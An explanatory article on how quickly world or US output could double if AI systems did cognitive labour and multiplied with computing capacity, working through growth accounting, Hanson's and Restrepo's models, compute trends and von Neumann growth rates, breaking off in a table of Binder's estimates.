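# How fast economic output could double if cognitive labour grew with computing power

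## Output, doubling times and growth accounting

Economic output is the quantity of goods and services that a country, or the world, produces in a year. Economists usually measure it by real gross domestic product (real GDP), the value of that production adjusted for inflation. Output that grows by a steady percentage each year doubles at a regular interval, called its doubling time. World output now doubles in a little over twenty years.

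Suppose that AI systems came to do the economy's cognitive labour, meaning the work that people do by thinking rather than physical work, and that the number of these systems grew as fast as compute, the amount of computation that the installed stock of chips can perform per unit of time. Estimates of how long total output would then take to double range from a few months to about as long as it takes today. These estimates can be compared only if they measure the same thing, so this section defines the measures first.

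### The present pace

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects world output to grow by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, after 3.5% in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Output doubles in 20 years at 3.5% annual growth and in 23 years at 3.1%. Growth averaged 3.7% a year in 2000–2019, a doubling every 19 years, according to an earlier IMF report cited in NCB Capital Markets' *IMF Cuts the Outlook for Global Growth* (2026). AI already figures in the forecasts, mainly as business spending. The IMF says investment in AI infrastructure is offsetting the energy shock from the war in the Middle East, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026).

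The United States grows more slowly than the world as a whole. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which produces the US national accounts, put growth in calendar 2025 at 2.1%, before its annual revision in September 2026. The IMF forecasts 2.3% for both 2026 and 2027. At these rates, output would double in about 33 and 30 years respectively. *Real Gross Domestic Product*, a FRED data series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis maintains, shows similar growth of 2.5% to 2.9% in each year from 2022 to 2024.

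The latest quarter's growth rate is much higher, but a single quarter is an unreliable guide to doubling time. US output rose at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), and would double in about 16 years if it kept up that pace. BEA quotes quarterly growth as if the pace had lasted a full year; the rise within the quarter was 1.1%, as The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) points out. Quarterly growth also varies widely. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charts annualised growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth, which imply doubling times of almost 700 years, 18 years and almost 350 years.

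Revisions add to the noise in growth figures. BEA first published growth of 1.4% for the last quarter of 2025, then revised it to 0.7%, and Brown's chart shows a still lower figure. A doubling time is meaningful only if the growth rate behind it has held for several years.

### GDP and gross output

GDP is the value of everything producers within a country make, minus the goods and services they use up in making it. Gross output leaves out that subtraction, so it counts all producers' sales, including those to one another. An example with three firms shows the difference. A power company, which for simplicity buys nothing, sells electricity to a data centre. The data centre sells computing to a software firm, which sells its product to households.

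| Firm | Sales | Purchases from other firms | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power company | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Data centre | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Software firm | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Total | 180 | 80 | 100 |

Gross output is 180. GDP is 100, whether measured as the sum of the value each firm adds or as what households pay for final goods. If every firm doubles its sales and purchases, gross output rises to 360 and GDP to 200. The two measures double in the same time as long as the mix of production stays the same.

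The difference between gross output and GDP matters when the chain of firms changes. Suppose the software firm stops running its own AI model and buys access from a new model developer. The developer pays the data centre 60 for computing and charges the software firm 80. Households still pay 100 for the same product. Total sales are now 20 + 60 + 80 + 100 = 260, so gross output has risen by 44% while GDP is unchanged. In general, the growth rate of gross output equals the growth rate of GDP plus the growth rate of sales per unit of GDP. Sales per unit of GDP rise when the chains of firms selling to one another get longer.

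Official US data show such a gap in the second quarter of 2026, when real gross output rose at an annual rate of 5.0% and real GDP at 2.2%, according to BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). If those rates continued, gross output would double in 14 years and GDP in 32, so the choice of measure can more than double the estimated doubling time. The gap was widest in private services, where gross output rose 6.0% and value added 2.5%. A single quarter does not establish that supply chains are lengthening permanently.

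GDP counts a firm's purchase of a chip or a robot as investment because the firm does not use it up at once. An economy that put all its extra production into building more machines would therefore record rapid GDP growth while households consumed no more than before. GDP also excludes imports, so the IMF expects the large import content of American AI investment to offset the boost that this investment gives to US growth, The Straits Times reports.

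Most authors in the debate are writing about GDP, or at least their readers think so. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) collect several of the best-known claims and treat them all as being about GDP growth. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested about 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* of growth rates of 30% a year or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas interpret as growth of 100% a year. The passages they quote from Aschenbrenner and Douglas don't name a measure, but GDP is the natural reading. "Output" on its own means real GDP from here on.

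### From growth rates to doubling times

At a constant growth rate g, output after T years is (1 + g)^T times what it was at the start. Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

| Growth a year | Doubling time | Where the rate comes up |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | Close to the recent US pace |
| 4.7% | 15 years | The worked example of Moll and Imas |
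| 15% | 5 years | Top of Amodei's range |
| 30% | 2.6 years | Aschenbrenner's figure |
| 100% | 1 year | Douglas's doublings, at one a year |

Explosive growth means growth of world output above 30% a year, which doubles output in less than about 2.6 years. Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate approximates the doubling time well at low rates but underestimates it at high ones. At 2% it gives the correct 35 years, but at 100% it gives 0.7 years instead of one.

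Moll and Imas recommend starting from levels, by asking how much richer a country will be in 15 years. Becoming twice as rich in that time sounds like a lot, but it takes growth of only 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make the country ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times in 30. Their baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, which they decline to call a forecast, is growth of 4–5% a year, which doubles output every 14 to 18 years.

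They add that growth would not jump to its new rate immediately. If output is to double in 15 years but grows at only 2% a year for the first five, it has to grow at 6.1% a year for the remaining ten. Average growth over a period can therefore differ considerably from growth in the peak year, even when both describe the same path.

### Splitting growth into its sources

Doubling times describe growth without explaining it. To explain it, economists use growth accounting, which divides the growth of output among the inputs that went into it. The usual starting point is the Cobb–Douglas production function:

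Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (the stock of machines, buildings and software) and L is labour. A is total factor productivity, or TFP, which determines how much output a given quantity of capital and labour produces. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1. If capital and labour both double, output doubles. If only capital doubles, output is multiplied by 2^α, an increase of 26% when α is one third. Each further doubling of capital raises output by another 26%, so the same proportional gain requires ever larger additions of capital.

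Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln Y = ln A + α ln K + (1−α) ln L

The rate at which a logarithm changes over time is a growth rate. Writing g for growth rates, one gets the growth-accounting identity:

g_Y = g_A + α g_K + (1−α) g_L

Income shares give the value of α, which sets the weights. In competitive markets, firms pay for each unit of an input what one more unit would add to output. In the function above, one more unit of capital adds αY/K. Owners of the whole capital stock K therefore receive αY, a fraction α of all income, and workers receive the remaining 1−α. In their review of the theory, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) take capital's share today as 33%, which leaves about two thirds for labour.

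In an invented example, output grows by 2.3% in a year, capital by 2.4% and hours of work by 0.6%. Capital has a weight of one third, so it contributes 0.8 percentage points, and labour has a weight of two thirds, so it contributes 0.4. The remaining 1.1 points are TFP growth, the part of output growth that measured capital and labour do not explain. TFP growth includes better technology but also any errors in measuring output, capital or hours, so small changes in it call for caution. The US agencies do this calculation industry by industry, and BEA (2026) lists an edition that covers 1997 to 2024 and has the expansion of AI in its subtitle.

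The identity treats capital as though it grew on its own, whereas an economy builds its capital out of its output. If people save a constant fraction of income, capital ends up growing at the same rate as output. Putting g_K = g_Y into the identity and solving gives

g_Y = g_L + g_A / (1−α)

With a capital share of one third, each point of TFP growth yields 1.5 points of output growth in the long run, because higher productivity also leads to more investment in machines. TFP growth of 1.33% a year therefore makes output per worker grow by 2% a year. This matches Trammell and Korinek's figure for the developed world since the Industrial Revolution, where technology has raised each worker's effectiveness by about 2% a year. Over that time, output per person has grown at a roughly constant rate and labour's share of income has stayed roughly constant. Economists call these regularities the Kaldor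 facts, after Nicholas Kaldor, who identified them in 1957.

The same formula shows why full automation could raise growth so much. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines can substitute for people throughout production and natural resources such as land receive 5% of income. As machines accumulate, capital's share of income rises from 33% towards 95%, and the multiplier 1/(1−α) rises from 1.5 towards 20. If TFP growth stays at 1.33% and the workforce stays constant, long-run growth becomes about thirteen times faster, and the doubling time falls from 35 years to 2.6. The calculation doesn't require faster invention, but it does require that machines can replace people throughout production, which growth accounting cannot establish.

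Growth accounting can treat AI systems as either capital or labour. Trammell and Korinek treat the machines as capital that replaces labour. Other analysts count AI systems as part of "effective labour", which is the number of human workers plus the number of workers whose tasks the AI systems could do. The accounting identity holds either way, provided that no chip is counted as both capital and labour.

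A more serious limitation is that the Cobb–Douglas function holds income shares fixed however unbalanced the inputs become. It assumes that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another, is exactly one. Trammell and Korinek put the current elasticity between capital and labour at no more than one. If the elasticity is below one, an input that becomes very abundant loses income share, so its weight in the identity falls just as its growth accelerates.

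### Weights in real GDP

Shares matter on the product side as well. An economy produces computing, haircuts and wheat, and nobody can add those up in physical units. Statisticians combine them by weighting the growth of each product by its share of spending:

growth of real GDP ≈ the sum, over all products, of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

If computing grows by 40% a year and makes up 1% of spending, it adds 0.4 percentage points to GDP growth. If its share stays at 1%, after ten years the quantity of computing is 29 times as large, and GDP is about 4% higher than it would have been if computing had not grown.

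Falling prices can make the contribution smaller still. If the price of computing falls by 30% a year while the quantity grows by 40%, spending on it shrinks by 2% a year, since 1.4 × 0.7 is 0.98. If total spending in the economy grows by 5% a year, computing's share halves to 0.5% in about a decade, and its contribution drops to 0.2 points even though its quantity still grows by 40% a year. If the price fell by 20% a year instead, spending on computing would grow faster than total spending, its share would rise to 1.9% over the same decade, and its contribution would approach 0.8 points. A fast-growing product therefore raises total growth much only if buyers devote a substantial part of their spending to it.

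Growth accounting weights industries the same way, by their shares of value added. Of the 2.2% growth in US output in the second quarter of 2026, the information industry contributed 0.52 percentage points, according to Financial Express' *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate* (2026). Real estate and rental and leasing contributed 0.57 points, and transportation and warehousing subtracted 0.37.

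Prices affect measured growth in a second way, because statisticians mostly observe spending and divide it by a price index to get a quantity. For a given change in spending, a larger estimated fall in prices means faster measured growth. BEA, for example, raised its estimate of US growth in the third quarter of 2026 from 3.4% to 4.3%, a change The Rio Times attributes largely to revised software prices. The revision shortened the implied doubling time from 21 years to 16.

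New products create a deeper problem that no price index can fully solve. In an interview with Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, Philip Trammell said that real GDP "is not a quantity". He imagined an economy whose only consumption good is horses. Ten horses are better than five, and any ordinary index would record twice the consumption. Yet someone might prefer the life of a middle-class American to any number of horses. Measured consumption in the horse economy could grow without limit, and people with that preference would still rather have the American's life. A single number cannot fully represent both an increase in the supply of existing goods and the invention of new ones. Moll and Imas also warn that GDP may miss part of what people gain from AI. This weakens the link between a doubling of GDP and a doubling of well-being. It affects comparisons between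 growth claims less, as long as they all use the same official index.

Three answers have shaped the debate over how fast an automated economy would double. The first is that if AI systems do the thinking, more chips amount to more workers, so output grows at close to the same rate as the number of chips. The second is that an economy able to build all its own equipment without human labour can double in the time its factories, power plants and robots take to build another set of themselves. The third is that whatever is not automated limits growth, because the tasks and materials that remain scarce absorb a growing share of spending, and the whole economy ends up growing little faster than they do.

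## The case that output follows computing capacity

Labour has the largest weight in growth accounting, about two thirds, but it grows slowly. The world's population rises by about 1% a year, and each new worker takes about twenty years to raise and train. If AI systems could do the same work, firms could add labour by running more chips. Labour would keep its large weight but grow as fast as compute, which has recently doubled in less than a year.

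### From helping workers to replacing them

The economist Hanson (2001), in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, set out the argument in a small model that later work still draws on. It extends the Cobb–Douglas function:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Labour, L, counts people plus any machines intelligent enough to do a person's job. M is the stock of ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including people's education and training. Hanson sets the exponents α, β and γ at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02. These sum to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 71%, as if a fixed resource such as land limited production.

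At first, computers are too expensive to use for people's jobs. A computer doing a person's job would earn only that person's wage, while the same hardware earns more doing calculations that people do badly. Computers and people therefore do different jobs, and each makes the other more productive. As computers get cheaper, output rises, and wages rise in proportion to output per person.

As computers get cheaper, firms buy more of them for ordinary uses until another one would earn just as much doing a person's job. Firms then start buying machine workers too. Competition ties wages to the cost of a computer, so wages fall as computer prices do. The labour force then no longer depends on births and grows as fast as investors are willing to fund it.

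Hanson's growth rate takes the same form in both phases:

g_Y = (g_A + α g_H + γ p) / (1 − β − γ)

Here g_H is the growth rate of the human population and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. Once machines can do any job, the weight of 0.25 moves from people to computers. Hanson assumes that technology improves by 1% a year, that the population grows by 1.5% a year and that computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 35% a year. These rates are continuously compounded, so the doubling time is ln 2 divided by the rate.

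| Who does the work | Weight on people | Weight on computers | Output growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, helped by computers | 0.25 | 0.02 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machines, with some jobs kept for people | 0.05 | 0.22 | 31% | 27 months |
| Machines in every job | 0 | 0.27 | 45% | 18 months |

Growth rises about tenfold for two reasons. The rapid improvement of computers now has a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.02, which makes the numerator five times as large. Machine workers, unlike people, can also be built up by investing output, as other capital is, which roughly halves the denominator.

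In Hanson's model, output grows 45% a year, somewhat faster than the 35% a year at which computers improve. The stock of computers grows faster than either, at about 80% a year, because a growing economy spends more on them and each dollar buys more. Output therefore grows a little over half as fast as computing capacity.

The result is sensitive to the exponents. Raising all three by a fifth, while lowering technology growth to keep the starting point the same, cuts the new doubling time from 18 months to less than six months. The exponents then add up to 0.92, so the fixed resource limits growth much less. When Hanson lets technology improve with production experience instead of at a set rate, the model has no steady growth rate once machines have taken over even a small part of human work. He uses the set rate because it is the more conservative choice.

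Two other simplifications have the opposite effect. New capital in the model is ready for use as soon as someone pays for it, and it never wears out. The switch to machine workers is also sudden, though it is more gradual in a second version of the model that includes a range of jobs. In that version, if people's advantage over computers is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th, machines go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three quarters in four years.

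Hanson found some support for such growth rates in his earlier extrapolation of world economic history, which gave a median date of around 2025 for the economy to start doubling every one to two years. World output grew by 3.5% in 2025. This is evidence against the extrapolation, but much weaker evidence against the formula, which applies only once machines can do the jobs.

### When compute can do every essential task

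Hanson's weights stay fixed however plentiful machine labour becomes, which a sceptic could reasonably question. In *We Won’t be Missed*, the economist Restrepo (2025) reaches a stronger conclusion without assuming fixed weights. He assumes that people know how to turn compute into every kind of useful work, that each kind requires a finite amount of compute, and that compute grows without limit. He calls this knowledge artificial general intelligence (AGI). Restrepo discloses that he sits on an advisory council of Anthropic.

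He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand for output to keep growing, unless its value rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, growing food and maintaining infrastructure. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or live performance, can stay at a fixed quantity while the economy grows. He then shows that a competitive economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, because leaving any of it to a fixed number of people would limit growth in the rest of the economy.

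An invented example shows the mechanism. A product needs equal amounts of two tasks, and neither can replace the other. One unit of the first task takes 1 unit of compute. Only people can do the second, and 100 workers do 100 units of it. Output can't exceed 100, however many chips the economy has. Now suppose that AI learns the second task, at a cost of 4 units of compute. The economy splits its compute, Q, so that the two tasks stay equal, and output becomes

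Y = 0.2 × (Q + 400)

The 400 represents the 100 workers, each counted as the 4 units of compute they save. Production required both people and compute before automation, but afterwards their contributions add together. Doubling compute from 400 to 800 raises output from 160 to 240, a gain of 50%. Doubling it from 6,400 to 12,800 raises output from 1,360 to 2,640, a gain of 94%. As compute grows, workers account for a smaller share of output, so doubling compute comes closer to doubling output.

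Restrepo proves that in the long run output grows at the rate of compute for any production function with constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output. This holds however hard it is to substitute one task for another, because compute expands all the tasks together. Output grows even faster if compute is also used for scientific research.

This generality depends on a broad definition of "compute". For physical work, Restrepo treats compute and energy as one bundle and assumes that computers can control whatever machinery they need. The model has no separate stock of factories or robots that could grow more slowly than the supply of chips. If AI did only the cognitive work, physical tasks would remain bottlenecks and his theorem would not apply.

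Trammell and Korinek describe the same change in terms of capital in general. If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, output is the sum of what each produces:

Y = A K + B L

A is now the output of one machine in a year, measured in machines. With a saving rate s and depreciation d, the stock of machines grows at s × A − d, and output soon grows at that rate too. People's contribution, B L, shrinks to a negligible share of output. Diminishing returns, which normally stop an economy from growing just by adding capital, disappear because each new machine also adds labour.

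Machines need not be perfect substitutes for labour. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one, output per machine falls as machines multiply but never drops below a minimum. Growth can continue on capital alone if that minimum is high enough for saving to exceed depreciation. If technology also raises A, growth keeps accelerating. Trammell and Korinek add that this could begin without better machines, since rising wages would eventually make even expensive robots worth building.

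### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. The total passed the equivalent of 15 million Nvidia H100 chips in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

The seven-month figure comes from a trend that Epoch AI fitted to quarterly sales, so it does not directly measure the chips in use. The difference is small while growth is this fast, because most of the stock is less than two years old. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Only Nvidia's figures go back to 2022, so the early part of the trend is based on one company's sales.

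Growth has since slowed. Epoch AI now finds that the capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Its data show signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant. The computing performance of the largest single AI systems also doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Nine months is therefore the better estimate of the current doubling time, while seven months better fits the whole period since 2022.

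Compute can grow because firms buy more chips or better ones, and the mix changes from year to year. Epoch AI estimates units and compute for each type of chip, so readers can work out how much of the growth came from more chips and how much from better ones. Epoch AI's *AI chips* provides the most recent case, a single quarter's change in shipments of Google's TPU chips by the manufacturer Broadcom.

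| Shipments compared | Number of chips | Compute | Compute per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, third quarter of 2022 to third quarter of 2023 | × 1.8 | × 4.6 | × 2.6 |
| Nvidia, third quarter of 2023 to third quarter of 2024 | × 2.7 | × 2.4 | × 0.9 |
| Broadcom TPUs, second to third quarter of 2026 | × 1.65 | × 2 | × 1.2 |

In the first of these periods, Nvidia's customers were replacing the older A100 with the H100, so most of the growth came from better chips. A year later the average chip was slightly weaker, because a quarter of the units were H20s, a less powerful version for the Chinese market. All the growth that year came from selling more chips.

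Raw arithmetic is also an incomplete measure of how much work chips can do, because running an AI model depends on memory and communication between chips as well. Epoch AI built an index that accounts for these and found that the capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Better software adds to this growth. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) report that the price of running models that reach a given score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from $20 to about $0.04 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) in less than three years. They take this as a tenfold gain in efficiency each year. Multiplying that by the 2.5-fold annual growth in compute available for running models gives an "AI population" that grows 25-fold a year, or doubles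 every two and a half months.

That estimate is much weaker than the count of chips. Prices also fall because hardware gets cheaper and sellers accept thinner margins, neither of which reduces the compute a model needs. The estimate also holds ability fixed at the level of an early chatbot. Even a vast number of such systems could not do most jobs, and more capable systems use far more compute for each task.

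A further argument suggests that output could rise more than in proportion to the chips. Epoch AI points out that a developer trains a model once and can then run any number of copies. With twice the chips, it can run twice as many copies and also train a better model, which needs less compute for the same work. If T is training compute and I is the compute used to run the model, output is proportional to

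I × T^c

When training compute rises tenfold, the compute needed to run a model falls by a factor of 10^c. Epoch AI puts c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If c is 1, doubling both training compute and the compute used to run models would quadruple output. The trade-off holds only over a limited range, often a few factors of ten, and the calculation assumes that the price of AI output does not fall as output grows. The gain from training compute also overlaps with the software gains that MacAskill and Moorhouse count, since better training is one reason models have become cheaper to run. Multiplying the two gains would therefore count part of the same improvement twice.

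### A worked example

The growth of chips alone is enough to show how the argument produces doubling times of about a year. Suppose that cognitive labour earns 45% of income, physical labour 20% and capital 35%. These shares are illustrative. If AI already does nearly all the cognitive work, cognitive labour grows at the rate of compute, g_C, and growth accounting gives

g_Y = 0.45 g_C + 0.20 g_P + 0.35 g_K

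where g_P and g_K are the growth rates of physical labour and capital. With both of those fixed, output grows at 45% of the rate of compute. If compute doubles every 7 months, output doubles every 7 / 0.45 months, or about 16.

If capital grows in step with output, then g_K = g_Y. Solving the equation gives g_Y = (0.45 / 0.65) g_C, and output doubles every 10 months. If robots also make physical labour grow as fast as compute, output grows at the same rate, which is Restrepo's case.

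| What grows besides compute | Compute doubles every 7 months | Compute doubles every 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 months | 20 months |
| Capital, in step with output | 10 months | 13 months |
| Capital and physical labour | 7 months | 9 months |

Automating physical labour shortens the doubling time only from 10 months to 7, because the Cobb–Douglas function holds cognitive labour's share of income at 45% however abundant that labour becomes. The first two rows depend entirely on that assumption.

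### Why the effect starts late

The example begins when AI already does almost all cognitive work. Before that point, AI workers are a small addition to a very large human workforce, so doubling their number has little effect on the growth that matters, which is growth in the combined effective labour of people and AI systems.

In his draft essay *Taking AGI Literally* (2026), the economist Cunningham defines AGI as the ability to do every task that any person can do, including physical tasks through a robot. He supposes that there are 100 million AI workers at the start and that their number doubles every year. The 100 million is roughly the number of H100 equivalents he expects in 2030, at one worker per chip.

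The AI workforce takes 5.2 years to match the world's human workforce of about 3.6 billion. If all the AI workers were in the United States, they would match its workforce of about 170 million in nine months.

| Years from the start | AI workers | Growth in effective labour over the next year, world | The same, if all are in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million | 3% | 37% |
| 2 | 400 million | 10% | 70% |
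| 4 | 1.6 billion | 31% | 90% |
| 6 | 6.4 billion | 64% | 97% |
| 8 | 25.6 billion | 88% | 99% |

If all the AI workers were American, the US labour force would grow by 37% in the first year and take about four years to come close to doubling annually, though Cunningham writes that it would roughly double each year. For the world as a whole, the first doubling of effective labour would take a little over five years, the second about 19 months and the third about 15 months. Output alone would show little that was unusual for the first two years.

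The starting number is uncertain, but exponential growth reduces the effect of any error. If the stock of 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026 grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach 100 million in early 2028, ahead of Cunningham's date. It is much harder to estimate how many workers those chips could replace. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations a second. On that basis, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers if software were as efficient as the brain. Restrepo cites estimates for the brain as high as 10^18. A thousandfold difference is about ten doublings, so it would delay the effect by about six years if compute doubled every 7 months, or seven and a half if it doubled every 9, without changing the eventual doubling time.

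Cunningham's draft also contains an arithmetic error. He gives labour a share of two thirds and writes that GDP would go up by a third each year if labour doubled. With capital fixed, the Cobb–Douglas function multiplies output by 2^(2/3), a rise of about 59%, so he understates his own case. He then says, correctly, that once capital has grown in proportion, output doubles whenever labour does.

He also considers the objection that new technology takes decades to spread. In his example, potential output doubles annually, but actual output closes only 3.5% of the gap to potential output each year, a half-life of 20 years. After five years potential output is 32 times its starting level, so closing even a small part of the gap more than doubles actual output. Solving the equation with his numbers shows that actual output first doubles in the fifth year and nearly doubles annually from about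 the eighth.

This reply is less convincing than the arithmetic suggests. His formula assumes that firms absorb more new technology each year simply because the gap has widened, but whether they could is the point in dispute. He also assumes that potential output doubles from the first year, which the AI workforce in his scenario could not achieve for the world as a whole.

### How much capital a yearly doubling allows

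In the worked example, letting capital keep up with output shortened the doubling time from 16 months to 10. Capital can keep up only if people save enough to pay for it. The stock grows by what they invest, s × Y, minus what wears out, d × K. Dividing by K and rearranging gives the condition for steady growth:

Y / K = (g + d) / s

In round numbers, the present saving rate is 25%, depreciation is 5% and growth is 3%. At these rates, output is 0.32 times the capital stock, so capital is worth about 3.1 years of output. For output to double every year, the growth rate g must be 69%, continuously compounded. At the same saving and depreciation rates, output then has to be about three times the capital stock, so capital can be worth only a third of a year's output, roughly a ninth of today's ratio.

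More saving would help only to a limited extent. Even if people invested everything, doubling output every year would limit capital to 1.35 years' worth of output, less than half the present ratio. Trammell and Korinek find that the saving rate could rise or fall as returns on capital increased, so the theory gives no reason to expect a large rise in saving.

The Cobb–Douglas function can meet this condition, because output per machine rises as labour becomes abundant. Buildings and equipment would run around the clock, with far more AI labour directing each of them. Starting from today's ratio of output to capital, with compute doubling every 7 months and a quarter of output invested, output would at first double about every 15 months. After about four years, the ratio would be halfway to its new level and output would double every 12 months. Output would reach the 10-month pace only later.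 The economy would also have to earn a return of more than 100% a year on its capital, so that an average machine paid for itself within ten months.

The example has so far ignored the cost of chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse use an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in new chips grows about 1.35-fold a year. The rest of the 2.5-fold annual growth comes from spending, which nearly doubles every year. Spending on chips can't outgrow the economy indefinitely, but it can while it is still a small part of the economy. Trammell and Korinek note that all information-processing equipment came to less than 2% of US GDP in 2024.

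Once spending on chips is a constant share of output, compute grows only at the rate of output plus the rate at which chips get cheaper. Hanson's formula describes exactly this situation. With the illustrative shares, no other technical progress and chips improving 1.35-fold a year, it gives

g_Y = (0.45 × 0.30) / (1 − 0.35 − 0.45) = 0.675

Output then doubles about every 12 months, and compute every eight and a half months. The chip stock is already growing at close to the rate such an economy could sustain. Today that growth depends on chips taking a rising share of spending, whereas in such an economy it would depend on the rapid growth of output.

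All these figures require an economy whose capital produces about three times its own value every year, compared with about a third today. Abundant cognitive labour could raise that ratio by getting more out of each factory and power plant, but only as far as the equipment is physically able to produce more.

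## The case that output doubles as fast as machines can be copied

More chips raise output only if there are power plants to run them and factories, mines and vehicles for them to control. Another argument therefore considers equipment in general. Today, a country that doubled its stock of factories would soon run out of people to staff them. If machines could do every job, including building more machines, that limit would disappear. The doubling time of output would then depend on how long the economy's equipment takes to build a copy of itself.

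### What chips could earn and how fast organisms multiply

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, made the argument in a 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. He starts with what a chip could earn. An H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars and, by his estimate, can perform about as much computation as a human brain. An AI worker needs no sleep, holidays or schooling, so it can work all 8,760 hours of the year. At $100 an hour, which millions of Americans already earn, it would bring in $876,000 a year. A $30,000 chip would pay for itself in 300 hours, or less than two weeks.

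This payback time shows how badly investors would want more chips, but not how fast output would double. The wage of $100 an hour is high because skilled people are scarce, and it would fall as AI workers multiplied. The chip's owner could also turn a year's earnings into 29 more chips only if factories could make them.

Shulman uses biology as a guide to how fast production could be. Organisms are complete production systems that turn energy and raw materials into other organisms, and some complex ones do this in days. The introduction to the interview describes a doubling of the machine economy every few months as a possibly conservative estimate.

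One objection is that an industrial economy has far more parts than an insect and should take longer to copy. Shulman's estimate allows for some of this, since it gives machines months where organisms need days. He also uses biology mainly to show that today's industry is far from any physical limit on copying speed. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) note that some bacteria double within hours but are probably too simple to build anything like a modern economy. Fruit flies have brains and can double in days under good conditions, though Davidson and Hadshar concede that they too may be too limited. Biology shows that very fast copying is physically possible, but an estimate for steel mills and power plants has to be based on evidence about those facilities.

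### The von Neumann growth rate

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can grow when it reinvests everything it produces in copying its own equipment. This is called the von Neumann growth rate.

A simple example is an imaginary economy with one kind of machine and one material, steel. In the machine factory, each machine makes 1.6 new machines a year, and each new machine requires 10 tonnes of steel. In the steel mill, each machine makes 16 tonnes of steel a year. One machine in ten wears out each year. The economy starts with 100 machines to divide between the factory and the mill.

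| Machines in the works | Machines in the mill | Steel made (tonnes) | New machines | Increase after wear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 320 | 32 | 22 |
| 50 | 50 | 800 | 80 | 70 |
| 20 | 80 | 1,280 | 32 | 22 |

In the first row the works run short of steel, and in the last the mill makes more steel than the works can use. The even split is best because the mill makes exactly as much steel as the works need. The stock of machines then grows at a continuously compounded rate of 0.7 a year and doubles in ln 2 / 0.7 years, or about twelve months.

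The same answer follows from counting the machine time that goes into one new machine. It takes 1/1.6 = 0.625 machine-years in the works and 10/16 = 0.625 in the mill, so

g = 1 / (0.625 + 0.625) − 0.1 = 0.7

If the works became twice as fast, growth would rise only to 0.97 a year, a doubling in just under nine months, because the steel would still take as long to make. The growth rate depends on the whole supply chain, including the slow parts.

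For an economy with many industries, the condition is

x = A x + D x + g B x

Here x lists each industry's output. A x is what the industries use up in production, D x replaces equipment that wears out, and g B x is the new equipment they need to grow at the rate g. The equation leaves no output for households. The von Neumann rate is the value of g at which some workable mix of industries satisfies the equation.

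### An estimate from American industry

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, made this calculation for the United States in his essay series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He revised the first part in May 2026 with more realistic costs for robots and computing, which lowered the growth rates moderately.

Binder divides the economy into 398 sectors using BEA's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each industry buys from every other. He adds data on the equipment and buildings each sector owns and how fast they wear out. He also includes roads, water systems and public power plants, bringing total capital to about $34 trillion.

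Much of this capital stands idle for part of the week, so he compares four levels of use. The lowest is how plants actually operated. At full production, no machines sit idle during existing shifts. At the emergency level, plants run day and night, as in a wartime mobilisation, with realistic stops for maintenance. The highest level is a theoretical maximum of 168 hours a week without stops.

| Use of equipment | Free labour | Central robot and computing costs | Costs ten times as high |
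|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 (14 months) | 0.56 (15 months) | 0.33 (25 months) |
| Full production | 0.77 (11 months) | 0.72 (12 months) | 0.42 (20 months) |
| Emergency | 0.85 (10 months) | 0.79 (11 months) | 0.46 (18 months) |
| 168 hours a week | 1.38 (6 months) | 1.26 (7 months) | 0.69 (12 months) |

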